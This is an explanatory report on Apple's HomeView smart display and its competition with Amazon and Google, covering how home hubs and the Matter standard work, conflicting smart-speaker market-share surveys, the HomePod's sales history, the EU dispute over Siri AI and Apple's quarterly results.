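# HomeView and Apple's smart-home rivalry with Amazon and Google

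## Smart-home hubs and who sells them

Apple HomeView is a smart display for the home, with a touchscreen, loudspeaker, microphones and voice assistant. Apple announced it on 13 October 2026, priced at $299, together with doorbells, cameras, locks and thermostats from LG and Schneider Electric. Amazon and Google have sold comparable devices for years, and both led this market before Apple's first loudspeaker with a voice assistant, the HomePod, went on sale in 2018. Analysts see HomeView as an attempt to catch up. It is hard to say how far behind Apple was at the launch, because published figures for the HomePod's share in the United States range from 6% to 18%.

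### From a spoken request to a lamp

A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo or Apple's HomePod, is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, the software that interprets and answers spoken requests. A smart display, such as Amazon's Echo Show or Google's Nest Hub, adds a touchscreen, so it can also show a recipe or the picture from a doorbell camera. A home hub stays at home and links locks, lights, cameras and sensors to each other and to their owner's phone. One device can do all of this, but a hub doesn't need a screen. According to Apple's *Home app* page, HomeView, the HomePod, the smaller HomePod mini and the Apple TV 4K, a box that plugs into a television, can all serve as home hubs.

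Suppose someone says the assistant's wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Siri", and then "turn off the hall lamp". The microphones run all the time, but at first a small program on the device checks only for the wake word. Once the program detects it, other software converts the rest of the sentence into text, and the assistant identifies the accessory and the requested action, then produces a short instruction to turn off the lamp. Depending on the company and the request, this processing happens on the device, on the company's servers, or partly on each.

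The hub passes that instruction on over a radio link. Cameras and other accessories that plug into the mains mostly use Wi-Fi, which carries a lot of data but drains a battery quickly. Door sensors and many locks must run on batteries for months, so they use slower, low-power radio systems such as Bluetooth, Zigbee or Thread. In a Thread network, mains-powered accessories relay messages for their neighbours, which helps a signal reach a lock at the far end of the house. One device, often the hub, connects the Thread network to the home Wi-Fi. Finally, a chip in the lamp cuts the current, or a small motor in the lock turns the bolt. The accessory reports its new state, and the phone app shows the lamp as off.

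Some Wi-Fi accessories take commands from their manufacturer's servers instead. The assistant company's server contacts the manufacturer's server, which contacts the accessory. This arrangement needs no hub, but it stops working when the internet connection fails.

A hub does much of its work without voice commands. Apple lets owners of compatible accessories automate them by time of day, location or sensor readings. A hall light that comes on when a sensor detects movement needs a device in the house to link it to the sensor, since the owner's phone may be at the office. A command sent from the office to lock the front door also goes over the internet to the hub first. A speaker that doubles as a hub is therefore harder to replace than one that only plays music, which gives the companies a reason to compete to sell it.

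### What Matter changed

For years each company ran its own system. Apple's was HomeKit, now Apple Home, which MacRumors describes as a framework for linking accessories and controlling them from Apple products. A light bulb maker had to support HomeKit, Amazon's Alexa, Google Home and Samsung SmartThings separately, or choose among them, and buyers had to check the logos on the box for compatibility. Apple's strict requirements for accessory makers held HomeKit back, according to AppleInsider's *Why Apple's smart home speaker dreams are still falling short*, an article on 2024 survey data.

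Matter is an industry standard that lets one accessory work with Apple's, Amazon's and Google's systems. A household can connect the same lock to Apple Home and Alexa at once. The three companies developed Matter with many others, and the first version came out in 2022. It defines a common set of commands (on, off, lock, set to 20 degrees) and how a new accessory proves its identity and joins the home network. The messages travel over Wi-Fi, Ethernet or Thread.

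AppleInsider argued that people with a smart home tend to keep the setup they have, and that Apple could hardly win them over without persuading them to overhaul it. Households with Matter accessories have less to replace, so a family with an Echo and a dozen Matter bulbs can add a HomeView and keep the bulbs. But Matter doesn't let the Echo run Siri, so a family that wants Siri in every room still has to buy Apple's speakers.

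Matter also covers mainly basic control. Apple's own app adds features such as lights that follow the sunrise (Adaptive Lighting), hands-free unlocking with a digital "home key", and AI summaries and search for camera recordings. The camera features depend on HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's recording service. Amazon and Google have their own extras. Automations do not carry over between platforms, so a household that moves from Alexa to Apple Home has to rebuild them. Matter added cameras only in late 2025, and each company still has its own services for storing and searching recordings, often with a subscription fee.

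### The market before HomeView

In the autumn of 2025, the research firm Parks Associates surveyed American households with internet access. Among those that had bought or received a new smart speaker in the past six months, 60% had an Amazon device, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2025). Another 18% had a Google device and 8% a HomePod, according to Parks Associates' *New data highlights key metrics informing leading consumer electronics companies and platforms*. The remaining 14% or so had other brands, including JBL, Bose, Sony and Sonos.

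Apple had plenty of existing customers to sell to. In the same research, 61% of US internet households had an Apple product of some kind, compared with 46% for Amazon and 29% for Google. Parks Associates also said that Amazon and Google serve the home as a whole, while Apple designs for the individual.

In August 2026, Parks reported that Amazon accounted for 78% of recent smart-display purchases (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). Google and all other makers shared the remaining 22%, and Apple did not sell a smart display. Parks also found that half of US internet households owned a smart speaker or display, nearly unchanged from 51% a year earlier.

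On the day of the launch, Bishop (2026) reported in *Apple challenges Amazon's Echo and Ring with its new smart home lineup* that Apple had 7% of US smart-speaker owners and Amazon had about two-thirds. Apple's 7% looks normal beside the 6% reported for 2024 by Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP), which surveys American electronics buyers, but much too low beside Statista's figures. Statista's *Alexa, What's America's Favorite Smart Speaker?* put the HomePod at 18% of owners, based on a survey from April 2023 to March 2024. The next edition, published by Voronoi under the same title in 2025, put it at 16% for calendar 2024.

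| Figures from | Period | Who was counted | Amazon | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statista | April 2023 to March 2024 | Adult owners, several brands each | about two-thirds | 24% (Google Home) | 18% |
| Voronoi, from Statista | January to December 2024 | Adult owners, several brands each | six in ten | 23% (Google Home) | 16% |
| AppleInsider, from CIRP | 12 months to June 2024 | Owners who bought in that period | 71% | 23% | 6% |
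| Advanced Television, from Parks | Autumn 2025 | Households with a new speaker in the past six months | 60% | 18% | 8% |
| Bishop | October 2026 | Owners | about two-thirds | not given | 7% |

### Why the shares differ

Part of the difference between Statista's and CIRP's HomePod figures comes from how they count brands. Statista lets people name every brand they own, according to a note in an earlier edition, *Popular smart speaker brands in the U.S. 2019*. Market.biz lists more brands from the 2024 survey of 2,584 owners: Echo 61%, Google Home 23%, Google Nest 16%, HomePod 16%, Bose 11% and JBL 11%. These add up to 138%, so owners named about 1.4 of these brands on average. CIRP's three shares add up to exactly 100%. Scaling Statista's list down to the same total lowers the HomePod from 16% to just under 12%, which closes a little under half of the gap to CIRP's 6%.

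The rest of the gap probably has to do with whom each firm surveys. CIRP's chart covers owners who had made a purchase in the previous twelve months, and The Mac Observer's *Even Apple Loyalists Prefer Amazon (and Google) Over HomePod* describes the source as a semi-annual survey of smart-speaker buyers. A HomePod bought in 2019 and still in use counts in Statista's survey but may not count in a survey of recent buyers. Statista also surveyed only people aged 18 to 64. How much each difference contributes is unclear.

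CIRP and Parks report similar market shares once their figures cover the same brands. CIRP divides the whole market among Amazon, Google and Apple, while Parks also includes other brands. Without those other brands, the Parks shares are 70% for Amazon, 21% for Google and 9% for Apple, close to CIRP's 71%, 23% and 6%. The two firms used different samples, taken more than a year apart.

Bishop's figure of two-thirds for Amazon would fit either CIRP or Statista's 2023–24 survey, but the 7% for Apple fits only CIRP. Bishop's figures therefore probably come from a survey that, like CIRP's, assigns each owner or purchase to a single brand, though it is unclear whether CIRP conducted it.

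None of these numbers gives a share of the installed base, the devices now in use. Many people own more than one speaker, and Echo owners more often than most. CIRP estimated that over 20 million US households, or 43% of Echo owners, had more than one Echo in 2021, according to MacRumors' *Apple Remains 'Largely Absent' in U.S. Smart Speaker Market* (2021). That implies roughly 47 million Echo households and at least 67 million Echos, counting only two for each household with more than one. The same calculation for Google gives about 21 million households and at least 29 million speakers. A count of owners therefore misses many of the Echos in American homes.

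Estimates of how many Americans have a smart speaker vary. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* reports that 35% of adults had one in February 2026. Parks puts the figure at half of internet households. In Statista's 2024 survey, 75% of adults owned none, which leaves 25%. These figures are not directly comparable. Parks counts households rather than adults, and one person may report a speaker that the rest of the family would not call theirs. Parks also includes displays and leaves out homes without internet. The trade press easily confuses adults with homes. The headline of Radio Ink's *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds* applies Pew's figure to homes, though the article correctly refers to adults.

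Another approach is to count users. EMARKETER's *Smart Speaker Users, by Brand* (2026) covers people who use a smart speaker at least once a month, and can count the same person under more than one brand. It groups the HomePod under "other" with Sonos speakers that run Alexa, so it gives no share for Apple.

Amazon leads Apple in every estimate in the table, but the ratio ranges from under four to one (Statista) to nearly twelve to one (CIRP). The Parks and CIRP figures are the better guide to what people were buying shortly before HomeView, and they put Apple between 6% and 9%. They may understate Apple's presence in home hubs, because some homes already have an Apple TV, which can serve as a hub but is not counted in smart-speaker surveys.

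### Fewer speakers each year

Apple brought HomeView into a shrinking market. In May 2026, the research firm TechInsights forecast that worldwide shipments of smart speakers and displays would fall 6% that year. A year earlier, it had expected modest growth. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) attributes the decline to pressure on household budgets, a lack of new hardware ideas, and owners keeping their devices longer. It adds that phones, tablets and televisions now have voice assistants too.

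An earlier TechInsights forecast was too optimistic. After shipments fell 7% year over year to 29 million in the first quarter of 2024, the firm expected generative AI assistants to restore growth in 2025. In December 2025, Counterpoint analyst Junaid (2025) was still examining why shipments were declining. Transforma Insights dates the slowdown to 2021 and attributes it to saturated markets, substitutes and privacy concerns.

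Shipments can fall 6% without any owners giving up their speakers. If people keep an Echo for six years instead of four, Amazon ships fewer but just as many stay in use. The forecast is also global. TechInsights' *Market Data* (2026) covers thirty manufacturers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Xiaomi in China and Yandex in Russia, so the decline may be larger or smaller in the American market, where Apple, Amazon and Google compete.

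Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Two weeks after Apple's announcement, Coats (2026), in *Smart Speaker Growth Flattens as Apple and AI Push Ahead*, reported that S&P Global, a financial data company, expected smart-speaker shipments to grow only marginally through 2030, while Apple and better AI helped the wider US smart-home market keep growing. Analysts expect the volume to come from accessories. ABI Research's *Smart Home Device Shipments by Region* (2025) forecasts that worldwide shipments of smart-home devices of all kinds will rise from 1.06 billion in 2025 to 1.5 billion in 2030, about 7% a year, and attributes the growth to the spread of devices that support common connection standards.

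Elizabeth Parks, the president of Parks Associates, argued in August 2026 that the next phase of growth would come from intelligence rather than hardware; the firm expects AI to give owners a reason to replace old speakers. Her comments followed press reports that OpenAI was developing a portable home companion. If she is right, a good part of Apple's sales would have to come from homes that already have an Echo, many of which belong to Apple customers. Levin and Lowitz (2025), in *Smart speaker for a last-minute gift?*, found that over a third of people who had recently bought an Apple device owned an Echo, while 12% owned a HomePod. Apple could also sell to the 42% of its customers who had no smart speaker of any brand, according to 2024 CIRP figures reproduced by AppleInsider. These customers would have no old speaker to replace, but they had also gone without one for the decade or so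 that Amazon had been selling them.

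## HomePod: why Apple trailed from 2018 to 2026

Apple introduced HomeKit, its system for controlling the home, on 2 June 2014, some months before Amazon's first Echo speaker. Apple (2014) gave the example of telling Siri you are "going to bed", which could dim the lights, lock the doors, close the garage and set the thermostat. The first accessories were not due on sale until June 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple HomeKit Launches With iOS 8*.

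Apple did not preview its own app for controlling HomeKit products until 13 June 2016, when it announced Home as part of iOS 10, that year's iPhone software. Apple (2016) counted nearly 100 products adopting HomeKit that year, with an Apple TV serving as the hub. By then Amazon had spent well over a year selling a speaker that took spoken requests from across the room, and Apple had no comparable product.

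### From $349 to $99 and back to $299

Apple unveiled the HomePod on 5 June 2017. Apple's *HomePod reinvents music in the home* (2017) gave a price of $349 and a December release date. In mid-November Apple delayed the release to early 2018, as MacStories' *Apple Announces HomePod Available to Order This Friday* recounts, and so missed Christmas, when smart speakers sell best. The HomePod went on sale in the United States, Britain and Australia on 9 February 2018.

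Apple's *HomePod arrives February 9, available to order this Friday* (2018) presents the HomePod primarily as a music speaker. It had a large woofer, seven tweeters and software that adjusted the sound to the room. It could not play music in several rooms at once or pair with a second HomePod for stereo until a software update later that year.

Rival speakers cost far less. The most basic Echo sold for under $40 around the HomePod's launch, according to *Apple HomePod is already losing the smart speaker battle*, by Bettina Büchel, a strategy professor at the business school IMD. In the spring of 2019, *HomePod Is Still Too Expensive* (Reisinger, 2019) listed the Echo Plus at $150, the Google Home at $129, and the smaller Echo Dot and Google Home Mini at $50 each. Apple had just cut the HomePod's price by 14% to $299, which was still about the price of six Echo Dots.

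On 13 October 2020 Apple (2020) announced a cheaper model, the HomePod mini. It was 3.3 inches tall, cost $99 and was due on sale the week of 16 November. The new standard Echo cost the same, according to TNW's *Apple stops selling the original HomePod to concentrate on the Mini* (2021). In March 2021 Apple ended production of the large HomePod, called the mini a hit and said it would focus on that. Stock of the large model lasted until mid-June, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's HomePod, HomePod mini 'largely absent' in smart speaker market*.

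Apple then had no large speaker for about a year and a half. It announced a second-generation HomePod on 18 January 2023, again at $299, and put it on sale on 3 February (Apple, 2023). The new model added a temperature and humidity sensor and worked with Matter accessories. MacRumors reported that the HomePod mini 2 reached stores on 30 October 2026, almost six years after the original mini.

### Six years of share estimates

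The earliest market-share figure came within two weeks of the launch. Reisinger (2018), in *Apple HomePod Has Already Stolen Some Market Share From Amazon's Echo*, reported that the investment firm Loup Ventures had surveyed 520 American consumers and put the HomePod's share at 3%, or at most 16 people. The same survey gave 15% to speakers running Microsoft's Cortana, which few speakers used, so its figures for the smaller brands deserve little weight.

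CIRP put the HomePod's U.S. share at 6% by the end of June 2018, according to Reisinger's *Apple's HomePod Is Starting to Capture More Smart Speaker Market Share* (2018). *CIRP Reports that U.S. Smart Speaker Installed Base Rose to 66 Million* (2019) shows it still at 6% at the end of that year. CIRP's *Smart Speaker Market Shows Continued Growth* (2019) gives 5% for June 2019, a few months after the price cut. Strategy Analytics' *New record for Smart Speakers as global sales reached 146.9 million* (2020) ranks Apple sixth worldwide for 2019, with 4.7% of sales.

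| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Amazon | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loup Ventures, from Reisinger | February 2018 | US consumers | 55% | 23% | 3% |
| CIRP, from Reisinger | June 2018 | US market, three brands | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| *CIRP Reports that U.S. Smart Speaker Installed Base Rose to 66 Million* | December 2018 | US speakers in use, three brands | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| CIRP | June 2019 | US speakers in use, three brands | 70% | 25% | 5% |
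| Strategy Analytics | 2019 | Worldwide sales | 26.2% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| CIRP, from AppleInsider | June 2021 | US speakers in use | 69% | about a quarter | about 6%, shared with Facebook |
| CIRP, from AppleInsider | Year to June 2024 | US owners who bought in that period | 71% | 23% | 6% |

Apple's share in the CIRP surveys hardly changed in six years, but the surveys were small. With 500 owners, 6% is about 30 people, and the sampling error is around two percentage points either way. The drop from 6% to 5% is within that error, and CIRP could also have missed a modest rise.

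HomePod shipments grew to an estimated 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2019, from 1.6 million a year earlier, according to MacRumors (2020), while the world market grew by 70% over the full year. Strategy Analytics found a larger change after the HomePod mini came out, and Gurman (2023), in *Apple set to challenge Amazon and Google*, cited the firm's figure of about 13% for the mini's share. CIRP found little difference between 2020 and 2021, according to MacRumors.

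Some of that gap could come from differences in what each firm counted, since a new product only slowly changes the total number of speakers in use. But CIRP's 2024 figure, which covers recent buyers, was again 6%. The mini's gains probably faded or came largely from outside the United States.

HomePod ownership among Apple's own customers rose much more. It was 2% in 2018, according to CIRP data reported by 9to5Mac, and 13% in the year to June 2024, according to AppleInsider.

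### Why so few people bought one

CIRP blamed the HomePod's price. More than half of Echo and Google Home owners had the cheapest model, and CIRP's co-founder Josh Lowitz told Reisinger that the HomePod would struggle without an entry-level version. The consultancy Deloitte expected the average smart speaker to sell for $43 in 2019. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, called the original $349 price "a disaster". The technology site Thurrott objected in *Apple's HomePod is a Failure* that Apple's customers had never minded paying high prices. It blamed a weak assistant and the speaker's dependence on other Apple products.

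The cut to $299 had no visible effect on Apple's share, but it was a poor test of whether price was holding Apple back, because the HomePod still cost twice as much as an Echo Plus. The mini was a better test because it matched the standard Echo on price. Gurman described it as more popular than the original, yet Apple's position in the CIRP surveys did not change. Apple still had nothing as cheap as its rivals' cheapest speakers. PhoneArena noted that the mini cost twice as much as an Echo Dot or a Nest Mini, and in late 2019 Strategy Analytics described Google giving speakers away in promotions with YouTube and Spotify. Price explains much of the first HomePod's trouble and a smaller part of the mini's.

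Siri's reputation began badly. In February 2018 Loup Ventures put 782 questions to three HomePods. Siri understood 99.4% of them but answered only 52.3% correctly, according to MacRumors' *Siri on HomePod Correctly Answered 52.3% of Queries in New AI Test* (2018). In the firm's earlier tests, Google Home had answered 81% correctly, Alexa 64% and Cortana 57%. Ten months later Loup asked 800 questions, and Siri got 74.6% right. *Google Assistant Wins Another Open Question Test* (2018) reports that Google got 87.9% right and Alexa about 72%. Search Engine Land's *Google Home wins smart speaker IQ test* called Siri's lead over Alexa the surprise of the test. CIRP's figures for June 2019 show no sign that Apple gained on Amazon that year, as it should have if correct answers sold speakers.

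Siri was more limited in the tasks it could perform than in the questions it could answer. When the HomePod launched, Siri could run only one timer at a time on it, although timers were among the most common requests. IMD contrasted Siri with Alexa, which had more than 25,000 "skills", add-on programs written by outside developers. The number of skills does not show that anyone used them, and Apple added support for multiple timers in September 2018. But in 2019 Siri still could not order a pizza or call an Uber, as Alexa and Google Assistant could, and Gurman rated it behind both in 2023. Siri's narrow range of abilities fits the sales record better than its wrong answers do.

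Apple's speakers also had few compatible accessories. Apple said at launch that hundreds worked with the HomePod, but Insider Intelligence's *Apple takes a page from the Google Nest playbook* (2021) still described HomeKit as tiny and as a limit on the mini. Matter then made many more accessories compatible with Apple's speakers, but Apple's share was no higher in 2024. That is weak evidence against the shortage as a cause, since households replace locks and thermostats slowly. A stronger reason to doubt that the shortage mattered much is that many people never connect a smart speaker to anything. AppleInsider observed that many owners would rather stream music or check the weather than automate a home, and those buyers had little reason to care how many accessories worked with HomeKit.

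Every HomePod also needs a recent iPhone or iPad (the earliest models worked with an iPod touch as well). Apple pitched the mini as the speaker "for anyone with an Apple device". When the first HomePod appeared, the analyst Jack Gold doubted that it would sell outside Apple's base, Mobile World Live reported. But the device requirement explains only part of Apple's low market share. About 61% of American internet households own an Apple product, according to 2025 figures from Parks. If the other 39% bought speakers at the same rate and none of them could use a HomePod, Apple's 6% of the market would be about 10% of the part open to it. Among Apple's own customers, all or nearly all of whom could have used a HomePod, three times as many had an Echo as had one.

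Apple was also late. Amazon released the Echo in late 2014, Google followed two years later, and the HomePod arrived more than a year after that. But Google had 24% of the American market by mid-2018 despite its own late start, and most of the market's growth was still to come. CIRP counted 36 million smart speakers in American homes at the end of 2017 and 126 million in June 2021. At least seven in ten of the speakers in use in 2021 had therefore arrived since the beginning of 2018, and nearly all of their buyers could have chosen a HomePod.

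Apple's late start hurt it more when people bought their second speaker. The proportion of smart-speaker households with more than one rose from 18% to 35% during 2018, according to *CIRP Reports that U.S. Smart Speaker Installed Base Rose to 66 Million*. Someone with an Echo in the kitchen has a good reason to choose another for the bedroom, since the two work together and answer to the same name. CIRP co-founder Mike Levin argued that switching brands becomes very difficult at that point. Apple's single $349 model was badly suited to competing for these additional purchases. By 2021, only 2 million American households had several HomePods, while about 8 million had several Google speakers and the Echo was even further ahead, AppleInsider reported.

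### The case for staying expensive

All of this assumes Apple wanted a large share. Büchel thought Apple was trying to corner the expensive end of the market, as it had with other products. Jan Dawson, another analyst whom Mobile World Live quoted in June 2017, thought it was smart to present the HomePod as a music device rather than just another smart speaker.

A rough calculation gives this view some support. The 2.6 million HomePods Apple shipped in the last quarter of 2019 were worth about $780 million at list price. Amazon shipped 15.8 million speakers that quarter, which would come to about $680 million at Deloitte's average of $43. Amazon's average may well have been higher, and neither company collected the full shop price on every sale. Even so, Apple may have taken in about as much money as Amazon with a sixth of the units. Apple does not publish results for the HomePod, so it is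 unclear whether it made a profit.

Apple's later decisions fit the premium explanation less well. It cut the HomePod's price after fourteen months, which Gurman called a rare move for the company. It then released a model at less than a third of the original price, and dropped the original speaker two years after the price cut, following what Gurman described as mediocre sales. The HomePod's sound was also not clearly better than that of other expensive speakers. Consumer Reports rated it "Very Good" but scored the Sonos One and the Google Home Max slightly higher.

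Because few homes had a HomePod, the speaker could also do little to promote the subscription services to which Apple had devoted an entire event in March 2019. Lowitz and Ives both told Reisinger that a smart speaker draws its owner towards the same company's other products and services, such as music and video subscriptions. Apple most likely began with a premium strategy and gave up part of it when the first HomePod sold poorly.

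### The hub that waited for Siri

A smart display offered Apple another way into the smart home, but the company took years to finish one. In January 2023, unnamed people with knowledge of the plans told Bloomberg reporter Gurman that the product would resemble a low-end iPad and could control lights and thermostats, handle FaceTime calls and attach to a wall with magnets. They said the schedule had already slipped and a launch before 2024 was unlikely. Apple declined to comment.

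Later reports put the hub's launch in spring 2025, then early 2026, then autumn 2026, though none of these dates came from Apple. MacRumors' *Apple's 'HomePad' Now Rumored to Launch Even Later Than Expected* attributed the autumn date to Kosutami, a pseudonymous leaker and prototype collector, and linked the earlier postponement to delays with Apple Intelligence. In July 2026, Gurman expected a hub built around Siri AI to launch between October and early 2027, according to MacRumors' *All-New Apple Home Hub Reportedly Launching as Soon as October*. Apple announced HomeView on 13 October 2026, about a year and a half after the first reported launch date.

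The new Siri probably does not account for the whole delay. Gurman reported the first postponement, without giving a reason, well over a year before Apple introduced Apple Intelligence. Reports consistently attribute the later postponements to Siri, though they rely on leaks and anonymous sources.

Foo (2026), in *Apple's Delay of Smart Home Display Launch Underscores the Importance of AI*, an ABI Research note from March, concluded from Apple's delay that the assistant had become the feature that sets one home device apart from another. The display's ability to recognise faces and tailor notifications to each person reportedly depended on the new Siri. Meanwhile, Amazon had released Alexa+ in early 2025, Google had announced Gemini for Home that August, and Xiaomi had a new assistant in its speakers. Foo argued that a display with the old Siri would have compared badly with all of these,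 so Apple had good reason to hold the hardware back.

Foo's list of rivals is a little generous, since it includes LG for a housekeeping robot it had shown at a trade fair and Samsung partly for a "vision" of the smart home. The argument also assumes that the rumoured cause of the delay is correct. If so, Apple's decision to wait is telling, because it could have sold the display first and sent the new Siri later as a software update. Apple had done much the same in 2018, when it released the first HomePod without stereo pairing and added it later, and Google was replacing the assistant on speakers and displays that people already owned.

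Foo did not expect a better assistant to be enough. He thought it was harder to get devices to share what they detect and to show people why they would want that. His examples include cameras and sensors that detect a fall and call for help, and a camera that sends the vacuum cleaner to a dirty patch of floor. A hub can do these things only if the household also owns the cameras and sensors, and Apple sold neither when Foo wrote his note.

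## The HomeView launch and how analysts read it

Apple unveiled HomeView on 13 October 2026, along with a second HomePod mini and a new Apple TV 4K. HomeView runs Siri, which Apple had upgraded over the summer, and works with new accessories that LG and Schneider Electric had built with Apple's help. Analysts saw an opportunity for Apple but weren't sure that Siri AI was good enough for the company to take it.

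### Three devices and seven countries

HomeView starts at $299 and comes in two versions with the same 7-inch screen. On the tabletop version, a hinge joins the screen to a domed loudspeaker. The other version hangs on a wall from a mount made by Schneider. Apple presents both as devices for a whole household. HomeView recognises up to six people by their faces and switches from a shared screen to each person's messages, calendar and reminders. Anyone in the room can ask Siri AI a general question. Siri AI can draw on someone's personal context, such as their messages and calendar, only with a paired iPhone or iPad recent enough to run Apple Intelligence.

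Apple took orders from the day of the announcement and put HomeView on sale on 13 November, two weeks after the HomePod mini 2. The accessories came later. Pandey (2026), in *Apple's smart home revolution starts today with HomeView and Apple TV 4K*, reported that pre-orders for them were open when HomeView reached the shops. The first owners had to start with whatever locks and cameras they already had.

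The new Apple TV 4K, which can serve as a home hub, also costs $299, more than double the previous model's price. The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026), a Reuters report, says rival boxes from Amazon, Google and Roku cost $200 or less. AppleInsider's *Apple's Home revamp is only half done, but the future is bright* (2026) calls the Apple TV overpriced and notes that the Home app has not been redesigned, but says the accessories suggest that Apple is committed to the smart home.

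HomeView is on sale in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Thesis9's *Why Can't You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026). Language probably explains much of the list, since English is widely spoken in all seven countries and Siri AI on HomeView is initially available only in English. Japan and Greater China, for example, are missing even though together they brought in 21% of Apple's revenue in the September quarter, based on figures in MacDailyNews (2026).

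### Why Apple left out the European Union

Apple says it isn't selling HomeView in the European Union because Siri AI isn't available there. The dispute over Siri AI began in June, when Apple unveiled it and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms.

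The law matters here because Siri AI can look through a user's messages and calendar and act in other apps. If Apple gives its own assistant that access, competing assistants can demand the same. Apple complained that under the European Commission's "extreme interpretation" it would have to open users' data to any assistant without "essential protections". Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, an Associated Press story. Apple said it had designed a solution and offered to introduce it gradually over 18 months, and that the Commission had refused. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which competing assistants would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He said the law does not stop Apple from introducing new products, so the decision was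 "Apple's and Apple's only".

These accounts are closer than they sound. The law doesn't ban Siri AI, but it sets a condition that Apple won't meet, at least not at launch. They disagree about whether Apple may launch first and give competitors access later. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported that Apple had given no date for an EU release. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, an article on the German site ifun.de, considered Apple's statement unusually sharp, and critics suspected a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU.

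HomeView is the first Apple hardware that the dispute has affected, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026). Apple's explanation is weaker for a home display than for a phone, because the argument in June was about iPhones and iPads. Apple says people without a compatible iPhone can still use HomeView's assistant to ask general questions and find music. Apple could perhaps have sold a HomeView in the EU that did not access data on anyone's phone, though it is unclear whether that would have satisfied the Commission.

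That is consistent with the critics' suspicion, but there is a simpler commercial explanation. Apple markets HomeView on what Siri AI knows about each family member. Without that feature, a $299 display would have compared poorly with cheaper ones from Amazon and Google.

The exclusion probably costs Apple fewer sales at first than the size of the EU suggests, because Siri AI is limited to English and Ireland is the most obvious EU country where HomeView could otherwise have gone on sale. The lost sales will grow as Siri AI supports more languages. Apple told investors in November that it was adding them quickly, according to MacDailyNews.

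### What analysts want from Siri AI

Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Reuters that Apple had to show its AI could do more than carry out basic voice commands. He wanted to see it simplify everyday tasks. He thought the opportunity was considerable because so many people already own Apple devices, but he expected households' use of the new features to depend on reliability, trust and ease of use. He doubted that households would buy more hardware for the AI alone.

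Analysts in the same Straits Times report named two hurdles for Apple: making its devices work with other companies' gadgets, and Siri's limited ability to give useful answers. Matter has already made compatibility easier for basic controls. Better answers from Siri may not be enough, since they did not visibly raise the first HomePod's market share. Pescatore's emphasis on everyday tasks is probably a better guide to what would sell a HomeView.

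In *Apple bets AI can finally make us want a smart home* (Fried, 2026), Paul Gagnon, a vice president at the market research firm Circana, said AI could help devices solve their own problems and work together. He said the smart home had been limited to enthusiasts and early adopters for quite a while.

Ben Wood, chief analyst at CCS Insight, thought Apple's products could attract people who had avoided smart-home devices because they seemed hard to set up and sometimes hard to use. But Apple's reputation for easy setup did not win many such people over to the HomePod.

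Fried also questioned whether people want another screen to talk to, since they already carry capable AI assistants on their phones. This objection is especially strong for HomeView because its most personal features require an iPhone or iPad that can itself run Siri AI. HomeView adds convenience, since someone with flour on their hands can talk to it from across the kitchen, and a child or guest can use it without borrowing a phone.

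The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES made a similar point in more favourable terms. Its *蘋果以HomeView補上家庭AI入口 Siri AI成熟度成使用頻率關鍵* (2026), published on 23 November, describes HomeView as a fixed entry point for AI in the home that extends Siri AI beyond the phone. It argues that how often people use HomeView depends on how mature Siri AI is. A household could buy a HomeView and use it mainly for timers and music, as many do with an Echo. Apple would then have made a sale without changing where people turn for an assistant. Sales figures alone wouldn't show the difference, and only Apple is in a position to know how often HomeView owners talk to Siri.

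Wood also told Reuters that Apple typically likes full control of the hardware it sells, yet here it was relying on LG and Schneider. After a closer look, he thought the collaboration went very deep and that Apple had made sure the design and engineering met its customers' expectations. The arrangement let Apple offer four kinds of accessory at once, none of which it had made before. It also ties Apple's reputation to other companies' locks and cameras at a time when, as Reuters noted, people are increasingly worried about hackers breaking into connected devices.

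### What HomeView could do for Apple's accounts

According to Reuters, investors were looking more closely at Apple's hardware for growth because regulators were putting pressure on its services revenue. Services include the App Store, iCloud storage and subscriptions such as Apple Music. Apple's results for the September quarter, published on 2 November, only partly support this.

| Category | July to September 2026 | A year earlier | Change |
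|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $57.6 billion | $49.0 billion | +17% |
| Services | $31.6 billion | $28.8 billion | +10% |
| Mac | $10.8 billion | $8.7 billion | +24% |
| Wearables, Home and Accessories | $8.3 billion | $9.0 billion | −8% |
| iPad | $6.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −10% |

Apple counts its home devices under Wearables, Home and Accessories, with the Apple Watch and AirPods. In Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026), the Apple commentator Jason Snell wrote that the category's weak performance explained Apple's big push into the home. Apple's finance chief blamed the fall on a difficult comparison with the previous year, when new AirPods and a new Apple Watch had lifted sales. Reports of the display go back years, so one bad quarter can't have prompted HomeView.

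HomeView could reverse that category's decline, but it would struggle to do much more. The category's revenue had fallen $713 million from the year before. To make that up in one quarter, Apple would have to sell about 2.4 million HomeViews at full price, nearly as many units as the HomePods it shipped over the 2019 holidays. Those sales would have added only 0.6% to the company's quarterly revenue. iPhone revenue grew by twelve times as much that quarter, so investors who want hardware growth have far more reason to watch the iPhone.

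HomeView may be worth more to Apple through services. Apple's services revenue grew at its slowest rate in three years, though Snell attributed much of the slowdown to exchange rates rather than regulators. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, a newsletter on the results, that Apple expected services growth to slow further over the holidays. According to Six Colors, Apple now gives subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, more daily use of the AI features that run on its servers. Apple warns HomeView buyers that usage limits may apply to Siri AI. If subscribers get a higher limit on HomeView too, a family that talks to the display all day would have a reason to pay for iCloud+.

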